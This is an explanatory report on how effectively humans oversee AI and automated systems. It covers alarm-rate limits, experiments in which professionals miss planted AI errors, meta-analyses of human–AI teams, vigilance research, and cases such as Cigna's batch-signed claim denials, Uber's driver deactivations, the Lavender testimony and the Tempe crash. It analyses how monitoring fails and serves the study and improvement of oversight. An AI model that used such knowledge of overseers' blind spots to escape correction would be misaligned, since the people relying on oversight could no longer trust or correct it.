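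Having the reviewer read only the files the software flags reduces false alarms and workload. If the software also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound decisions (495), and the reviewer wrongly upholds a tenth of those flags, she reads 585 files and stops about 122 decisions, 72 of them rightly, so precision rises to 59%. At two minutes a file, this takes 19.5 hours. Reading all 10,000 files would take 333 hours, and she might then catch 80 faults instead of 72, but only if she could keep up the same hit rate through about two months of full-time reading.

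The multiplication works only if the 80% comes from faults that the software has flagged. The software may flag mainly blatant errors, which are easier to confirm than errors in general. The alert can also influence the person's judgement. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a 2022 preprint, describes earlier research suggesting that people move their threshold in the direction an automated aid indicates, but not as far as they should. Testing the person and the software separately would miss this effect, so it is better to test them together.

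### Alarm limits in control rooms

Chemical plants and refineries have decades of experience with operators who receive too many alerts. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a report from an automation engineers' society, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", so a message that needs no response shouldn't be an alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds that operators must have enough time to carry out the response before the situation gets worse. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours.

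The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects limits for each operator. It attributes the targets to the standards bodies IEC and ISA, and the target for the average rate also to EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
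| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more alarms arrive than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The average of one alarm in ten minutes is based on how long an operator is expected to take to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant recover. The peak and flood limits apply to plant upsets, when alarms matter most and when, according to the IChemE Safety Centre, most alarm systems fail.

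Real plants can far exceed these limits. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where operators had to handle at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, when one every ten minutes would be 144. Esso's investigators counted 8,500 in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the published maximum that an operator can manage over the long term, but notes that the published limits need more human-factors research to validate them.

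A bank would need to adjust these figures. If its 585 alerts arrive over a 35-hour week, the reviewer gets about 17 an hour, nearly three times the control-room target. But at two minutes each, they take only 33 minutes an hour, so she can probably cope if they arrive fairly evenly. The IChemE Safety Centre also says its limits suit large plants with a central control room and other industries should adjust them. A bank can use the same method, working out how long one alert takes to handle and then limiting both the average and peak alert rates.

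When alerts exceed the limit, raising the software's threshold is the quickest remedy, but it makes the software miss more faults. It is safer to remove duplicates and alerts that nobody needs to act on. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that if too many alarms arrive while a plant is running normally, operators stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them.

### Published targets and vendors' claims

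The control-room limits cover how many alarms a person receives but not how many faults that person catches. No recognised body appears to publish a minimum hit rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for people who oversee AI systems in general.

The nearest equivalent is a planning assumption for industrial plants. According to HSE's *Control systems*, designers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may assume a lower failure rate, but no lower than one in a hundred. These figures cover the whole response to a demand for action, so they aren't hit rates. They also apply to operators with well-designed alarms and clear instructions, and it would be optimistic to assume the same reliability for someone looking for a subtle error in a loan file.

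Vendors of monitoring software may offer more impressive figures, which a buyer should treat as unsupported unless the vendor shows how it obtained them. Suppose a vendor advertises that 94% of its product's alerts are correct. A product with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would achieve that in a test where half of the outputs were faulty. At the bank, where 1% of outputs are faulty, 14% of the same product's alerts would be correct. The buyer needs to know both rates, the share of faulty outputs in the test, how the vendor defines a fault, and whether the figure describes the software alone or the software together with the person who judges its alerts.

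## How well do people catch AI errors in experiments?

In several recent experiments, professionals corrected only about half of an AI system's errors and also rejected some of its correct answers. Results improved when people knew the task better than the AI did or could check its answer against evidence. Most of these experiments resemble HITL oversight, because a person makes or confirms every decision. Few test whether someone watching a system notices that it has begun to fail.

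### A heart-sound AI that kept getting worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) looked at both questions in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 doctors still working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors.

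The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact they had edited its answers so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, then five, then none. In the last ten cases they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Psychologists call this method cognitive forcing. It is meant to make people think about the case before the AI's answer influences them.

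Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The sounds had not become harder. Participants who judged them before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate at that stage in the last block as in the first, but some changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing it. From the second block on, people's final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the unaided ones.

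In the first block, people made the opposite mistake and rejected correct answers. The AI was right 90% of the time and they were right 81% of the time, so they must have rejected between a tenth and a fifth of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught the one faulty answer.

In the last block, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the answer first. The researchers had predicted the reverse. The two groups diverged to a statistically significant degree over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but a simple t-test on the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09. With 24 people in each group, this evidence is too weak to show that judging first does harm.

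Few participants noticed that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly whether it had changed. Average trust in the AI started at 3.40 on a five-point scale and was still 3.03, about the midpoint, in the block where the AI was always wrong. Participants who judged first also became less confident in their own unaided answers, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the system.

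The experiment has clear limits. Every participant completed the four blocks in the same order, so fatigue or habit may have affected the results, and the effect of the mismatched pictures can't be separated from that of the AI's drop in accuracy. The participants also had no patient to examine. But a system that goes from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 cases should be much easier to notice than one that loses a few percentage points over a year.

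### Professionals with a biased adviser

People may also follow a faulty system when they know what is wrong with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the JRC recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment published in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

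One group had no AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" model, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, as the professionals were equally likely to follow either model. Those without AI favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model the professionals favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

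Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues read this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Yet the AI's slight influence was enough to reverse the group's preference between men and women. An employer could therefore find in its logs that recruiters overrule the software in nearly half of all cases, while their decisions still pass on the software's bias.

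The pay scheme may have made the result worse, because the third group could earn more by accepting advice it had been warned about. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by following either model completely. In the banking version, the generic model was also more accurate than the fair one, at 92% against 85%.

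In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said that at work they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override recommendations. The experiment never defined any single recommendation as wrong, so it can show how bias passes through human review but not what share of errors people catch.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment with a similar result. Participants saw simulated AI recommendations, whose racial bias the researchers had set at different levels, and then picked three of five candidates to interview. Their choices tended to follow the bias in the recommendations.

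### Wrong marks with the right answer alongside

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They also saw a list stating which of the five answers were correct, which made the fair mark easy to work out even from a single case. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers labelled the suggestion at random as coming from a colleague or from an AI system.

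When teachers saw a harsh mark labelled as a colleague's, their own marks were an average of 1.39 points away from the fair one. When the same mark was labelled as an AI's, the average distance was 1.59 points, which is 0.20 points, or 14%, greater. After statistical adjustment, Goulas et al. estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

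The suggested mark was three points too low, and teachers who thought a colleague had suggested it left nearly half of that error in place, even though they had the list of correct answers in front of them. This remaining error seems more important than the effect of the AI label, which has had most of the attention. The main problem may therefore be that people start from whatever figure is already on the page. An older study, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, likewise concluded that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice.

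Younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers, whom a school might well choose as its overseers, deferred most to harsh AI marks. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague. Their distrust does not seem to have made them check it more carefully. Megalokonomou also cautioned that each teacher did only one task, and that marking at work is more ambiguous and more rushed.

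In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ratings, for a d′ of about 1.1. Larger errors were easier to catch, with hit rates of 29% for ratings that were two points off, 41% for three points and 55% for four.

The experts also had their own ratings, which they could revise after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. They therefore ignored most of the AI's bad suggestions, but also most of its good ones. Their ability to tell good suggestions from bad had little effect on whether they revised their ratings.

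### Why a better AI is harder to correct

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

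Simple arithmetic explains much of this. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If each case has two possible answers and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the system is right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), while the doctor is right and the system wrong in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). They disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 69% of those.

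| System's accuracy | Doctor disagrees in | System is right in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% of cases | 37% |
| 90% | 26% of cases | 69% |
| 99% | 21% of cases | 96% |

Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and overrides an AI system whenever she disagrees with it. Accuracy rises to 80% if the system alone is 70% accurate, but falls to 80% if the system is 99% accurate. In the second case, she would disagree with the system 206 times in 1,000 cases, and the system would be wrong in only eight of those. She can improve on it only by knowing which disagreements to act on, and she may be unable to tell that from her own judgement of the case.

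Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey (2025) studied why highly reliable decision aids often lead to poor joint performance. In-Mind cites their work as showing that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems improve, and that human involvement tends to make decisions less accurate when the AI outperforms the person. Models have improved greatly since the experiments in the meta-analysis, so AI probably now outperforms people on more real tasks.

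In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a face-recognition algorithm. Those who trusted the algorithm improved more than those who didn't, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. Both groups were less accurate than the algorithm alone.

Whether such results count as a failure of oversight depends on the comparison. From the second block on, the heart-sound participants were right more often than the AI, so they were effective compared with leaving it unwatched. But a hospital in that position would have done even better by switching the AI off. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards, which a hospital has to choose between before it can judge whether oversight has worked: the human and AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the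 unaided human.

Most of these experiments also count every error equally, so they may underrate overseers who are good at catching the serious ones.

### Watching for rare faults

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on monitoring in which people watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Within the first half-hour, they began to miss more of these jumps. Psychologists have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many tasks where people wait for infrequent signals.

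Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that people who oversaw an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks missed far more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They monitored the system well when that was their only task. This suggests that a bank's loan officer would catch more of an AI system's errors if she didn't have to answer the phone while monitoring it.

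Rare faults are easy to miss even when people look at every item. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task resembling baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target rather than to a loss of sensitivity.

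Across all four blocks of the heart-sound experiment, half of the AI's answers were wrong. At the bank, six of the 210 results were wrongful refusals, or about 3%. If checking loan files is like checking baggage pictures, an officer who catches most errors in a test where they are common will catch a smaller share in her daily work, where they are rare.

Reliable automation also gives people less practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to current AI and cite studies in which sustained use was associated with weaker critical thinking and a weaker ability to recognise abnormalities. Experiments that last an hour can't measure this, so they may overestimate how well the same people would do after two years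 with the system.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they don't seem to work by themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues found no general benefit from them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same experiments, which they count as 74 studies, and found that only ten gave any group of participants feedback on the right answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

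Berger and colleagues compared each human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the plausible range runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. This is probably because an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need to see some outcomes before they learn which explanations to believe.

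The evidence that feedback helps is limited. No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Only 24 of the 370 results came from groups with both feedback and explanations. Repetition alone is apparently not enough. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

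Explaining what the system is bad at may be more useful. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger, Schindler, Onnasch and Roesler in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task, where people have to respond as the situation changes. A provider could tell the loan officer that the software often misreads self-employed incomes, so she would have a reason to check those files closely and leave most of the others alone. This helps only with weaknesses that are already known.

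Asking people to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer has had mixed results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, but the heart-sound study found no benefit. Schlicker and colleagues think it could still help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time.

It also gives the hospital useful data, an independent human answer for every case. The doctor who is right 80% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate system in about 2.6 cases out of ten, and with a system that is always wrong in about eight. A counter that raised an alarm at seven or more disagreements in ten cases would catch the total failure 88% of the time and give a false alarm in fewer than one in 200 batches of ten. Most participants in the heart-sound study never noticed that failure. The calculation again assumes that the doctor's errors and the system's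 are unrelated, and a small decline would take far more cases to detect.

Training in how AI works seems to give limited protection against its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested physicians who could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 physicians each had 20 hours of training, which covered how to spot the model's errors. Half received sound suggestions for six cases, and the other half received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six. The newsletter reports that the physicians still anchored on confident but wrong advice. All of them had been trained, so the trial can't show how much the training helped.

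Practice on known errors looks more promising. In 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people did short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. They then kept a better threshold for reporting targets when they went back to searching for rare ones without feedback. A bank could try this by starting each shift with a small batch of files, half of them containing seeded errors, and telling the officer how she did. The method was tested on pictures of luggage and may not work on loan files, but a trial would be easy to run.

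A second reviewer should help if the two people miss different errors. At the rates in *EduPanel*, if either of two independent experts could raise an objection, together they would catch 69% of errors instead of 44%, but false alarms would rise from 10% to 19%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because slight errors are hard for everyone to catch.

Reviewers may catch more errors together if they work in different ways. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with a team of AI agents on three laboratory experiments. The human detected 12% of the errors made by the agents under the team's lead agent in each of the first two experiments, and 26% in the third. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether results made physical sense. The experiments were real research, not a controlled test,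 so they don't show how many errors the team would have missed without the human.

### A case where review got better

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies debt cases in which the person sued doesn't respond. A court can then issue a default judgment, but a reviewer should first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the passages it relied on, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. Review time fell by 24% to 34%, depending on the requirement, although the saving was not statistically significant for two of the requirements.

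The reviewers could check the assistant's answers against the documents. For example, if it gave a date for the debtor's last payment, they could open the document at that passage and see whether the date was there. The heart-sound participants could only replay the recording and listen again. The AI also presumably made the errors in the court papers itself, whereas Schlicker and colleagues had written errors into the AI's answers and made them steadily more frequent.

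That comparison is with people working unaided, so it shows that the assistant helped the reviewers. It does not show whether the reviewers improved the assistant's results, which is the evidence oversight needs. Even so, a citation that takes seconds to check probably helps an overseer more than an account of the software's reasoning, which the overseer cannot verify.

### From the laboratory to the office

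Trained staff might do better or worse than these participants. They know their field, can look up missing information and may learn over months which kinds of case their system gets wrong. Berger and colleagues also cite an objection from Hullman and others that some experiments don't give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. Poor results in those experiments are weak evidence about human ability.

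On the other hand, staff at work are tired and interrupted, and they see far fewer faults per hour. Experience may not help them, either. In the heart-sound study, controlling for professional experience or self-rated skill did not change the results, but the study included only 11 experienced doctors and could have missed a moderate difference. The hiring and lending professionals also had relevant jobs, but they were asked to predict how well strangers would do at arithmetic or whether they would repay a small stake, which is quite different from reading a CV.

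Workplaces perhaps differ most in the feedback people get on their decisions. A radiologist may find out within days whether a suspected bleed was real, while a loan officer waits a year or two to learn whether a borrower repaid and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. If feedback is what makes AI explanations useful, they should help the radiologist much more than the loan officer.

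Nearly all of the recent findings concern approval. The teachers, the recruiters and the experts in *EduPanel* were each given cases to review. Their results apply most directly to HITL arrangements, and to the part of HOTL in which someone judges a flagged case. The evidence on monitoring comes mainly from experiments with clock faces and flight simulators, plus the one question about whether the heart-sound AI had changed. None of these experiments compared people who had to approve every output with people who could only intervene, using the same system and the same faults, so we can't tell from them whether AESIA is right to prefer required approval.

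## What do records from systems in use show?

Records from systems in use can show how fast people approve decisions and what an overseer was doing before an accident, but they seldom show what share of errors overseers catch. The best-known cases make human oversight look ineffective, but they come from leaks, lawsuits and a fatal crash, so they are a poor guide to how well oversight usually works.

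### 1.2 seconds per denial at Cigna

In March 2023 the newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how the American health insurer Cigna refused to pay for certain tests and treatments. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked each claim against a list of conditions for which Cigna accepted that procedure. If the claim didn't match the list, the program passed it to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signed the denial. Formally, this was HITL oversight because the denial needed a doctor's signature.

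According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 10,000 hours, the work of nearly 30 full-time doctors over the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 claims.

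Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds a claim, which is too little time to read a patient's file, but the average is hard to interpret because they signed claims in batches. Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 claims for the same test and diagnosis, spends 20 minutes checking that Cigna's policy excludes that combination, and then signs them all. She has also averaged 1.2 seconds a claim. She may have checked the rule properly, but she hasn't read any of the patients' files.

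Cigna told ProPublica that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

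If the policies are sound, a quick signature does little harm in a typical case, but it can do harm when something in the patient's file justifies an exception. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

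An error rate can't be estimated from one reversal, and appeals are a weak way to find the other errors. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If the program wrongly denied 1,000 claims and those patients appealed at the expected rate, 950 of the errors would never be reviewed.

The most important decisions probably came earlier, when Cigna chose what to put on the list. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Cigna added the test to the list after its staff estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. In Baum and Laux's terms, whoever approved that change exercised anticipatory control over thousands of claims. The doctors who later signed the denials may not have changed any outcomes.

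It is still unknown whether the doctors' review changed any outcomes. The former doctors said that the leaked spreadsheet counted denials. To judge the review, an outsider would also need to know how many of PxDx's flagged claims the doctors decided to pay.

### What has happened in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, saying their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, using PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that a plan promising a decision by a medical director can't be read to mean that an algorithm decides and the director merely "pushes the button". He added that if the doctors spent 1.2 seconds per request,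 as the patients alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

The judge ruled on how the law would treat such a review without finding that it took place. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and, as Courthouse News explains, doesn't decide the merits. The same order dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. It also barred three of the six patients from challenging PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the program had not handled their claims and they had none to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider problem for patients, who can't easily prove that an algorithm handled a claim when the insurer says it didn't.

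In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The program matches claims against a list, so it is simpler than most AI systems, but a doctor who signs its denials in batches is in much the same position as one who signs the outputs of a machine-learning model.

By August 2026 only two of the six named patients were still in the case. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to argue from 29 October 2026 until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for the end of November 2027. For now, the public has a figure from leaked documents, former employees' accounts and Cigna's denial.

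### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by London drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, a lack of evidence about human review counted against Uber. The company had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud, which ended their work, and the drivers wanted to know how the software had singled them out. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, notes that Uber called its decisions to shut them out final.

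The drivers' right to an explanation depended on whether humans had taken part in the decisions. The court read the GDPR as granting this right only for decisions based solely on automated processing, according to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three rulings. Uber said that staff in its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud.

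The court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop", according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. It found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide what to do.

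In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for withholding information it had been ordered to disclose, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

The appeal ruling establishes that Uber failed to prove meaningful review, but not that the staff in Kraków never read the files or that the drivers were innocent of fraud. A company could lose in the same way if its reviewers worked carefully but kept no record of what they read, whom they contacted and which signals they dismissed.

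Metikoš objects to the Amsterdam court's narrow reading of the right to an explanation because it gives people no right to learn how an algorithm works if a person made the final decision, even when the algorithm played a crucial part. Austria's data protection authority took the broader view in 2020 and granted such a request. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that can demonstrate meaningful human review has less to disclose, so drivers have little means of checking whether the reviewers had good information.

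### Twenty seconds per target

The shortest reported reviews with lethal consequences come from testimony, not from logs. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described an AI system called Lavender that marked people as suspected members of armed groups. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, handling dozens a day, and adding no value beyond a stamp of approval.

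The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate, and without published logs, outsiders can't determine how long a typical review took or how many officers worked this way.

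The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets, found about 90% of them correct and then allowed wide use of the system. For suspected junior militants, the remaining human check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A 20-second review could be reasonable if someone had already established that the target was correct and the officer only had to confirm a last detail, but the earlier check the officers described covered only a sample.

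If that is accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people Lavender marked were marked in error, and the check could catch only the women among them. An officer who spent two minutes on the same check would have caught no more errors. Interpreting review times therefore also requires a record of what the reviewer was asked to check.

### The crash in Tempe, second by second

Accident investigators can reconstruct monitoring failures in much more detail when both the machine and the overseer were recorded. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The safety driver at the wheel was on the loop, because the car drove by default and she could take over at any moment.

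The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019. Its timeline runs as follows.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The software switches repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises that she is in the car's path, but holds back any braking for one second |
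| About 1 second before | The safety driver looks up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds before | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 seconds before | The driver takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The driver brakes |

Uber had added the one-second hold to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. The gas-network monitor that waits for a second positive check involves the same trade-off. Uber's hold used up most of the remaining time.

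The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, or a little under 20 metres a second, when it detected Herzberg some 110 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 28 metres to stop, so the driver had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before the car would reach Herzberg. That left the driver about 4.2 seconds to notice, decide and act. The alert sounded when the car was less than four metres away, too late for any driver to use, so the driver had to notice the danger without it.

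The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This driver was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that she had been looking on and off throughout the trip at her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another phone.

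The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had also switched off the manufacturer's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Uber filmed its drivers and could have checked whether they were watching the road, but it rarely looked at the footage before the crash.

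Psychologists had known since Mackworth's clock experiments 70 years earlier that attention declines during monitoring, so Uber could have expected some of its drivers to lose focus. The driver nevertheless bore the criminal consequences alone, which comes close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging the company in 2019, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

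Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, contrasts Uber's "passive backup" with Waymo's remote assistants, whom Brown presents as human-on-the-loop oversight done well. The comparison is only partly fair, because a Waymo assistant responds when a car sends a request for help, whereas Uber's driver had to spot faults that the car had not detected. Waymo's arrangement also has a weakness. Requests can arrive faster than assistants can answer them, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

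The NTSB's reconstruction is strong evidence about one failure and the conditions that made it likely, but it can't show how often Uber's other safety drivers looked away or how often they took over in time.

### Three months of reading chat logs

Most overseers never face anything like the crash in Tempe, but they may struggle with the sense that nothing they do matters. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors at a German university who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months as part of their normal job. The assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. In Baum and Laux's terms, this was asynchronous HOTL oversight.

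The assistant took part in 2,493 interactions over the term. If each was a separate conversation and every tutor read the minimum for 12 weeks, the tutors read 480 of them, about a fifth.

In a workshop after six weeks, the tutors called the work tiring, boring and tedious, though some enjoyed finding misbehaviour, and one called it "a dopamine hit". Most of them doubted that their comments had any effect. They had reason to doubt it, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them change what students saw.

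In the ninth week the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and message the student concerned. Tutors also received replies to their comments. At the same time, the researchers used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly to keep its explanations short and have it give away less in its hints.

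The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing page, and one said the sharing page created "a sense of community". Seven of the eight gave higher ratings for mastery (roughly, how well they understood the task and their effect on it). But seven also rated the work as only as sociable as before or less so. The tutors remained unsure whether their comments made a difference, since the assistant had changed only once.

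The tutors also lacked a common standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone responsible for the assistant has to set that standard. Until someone does, nobody can calculate a hit rate for the tutors either.

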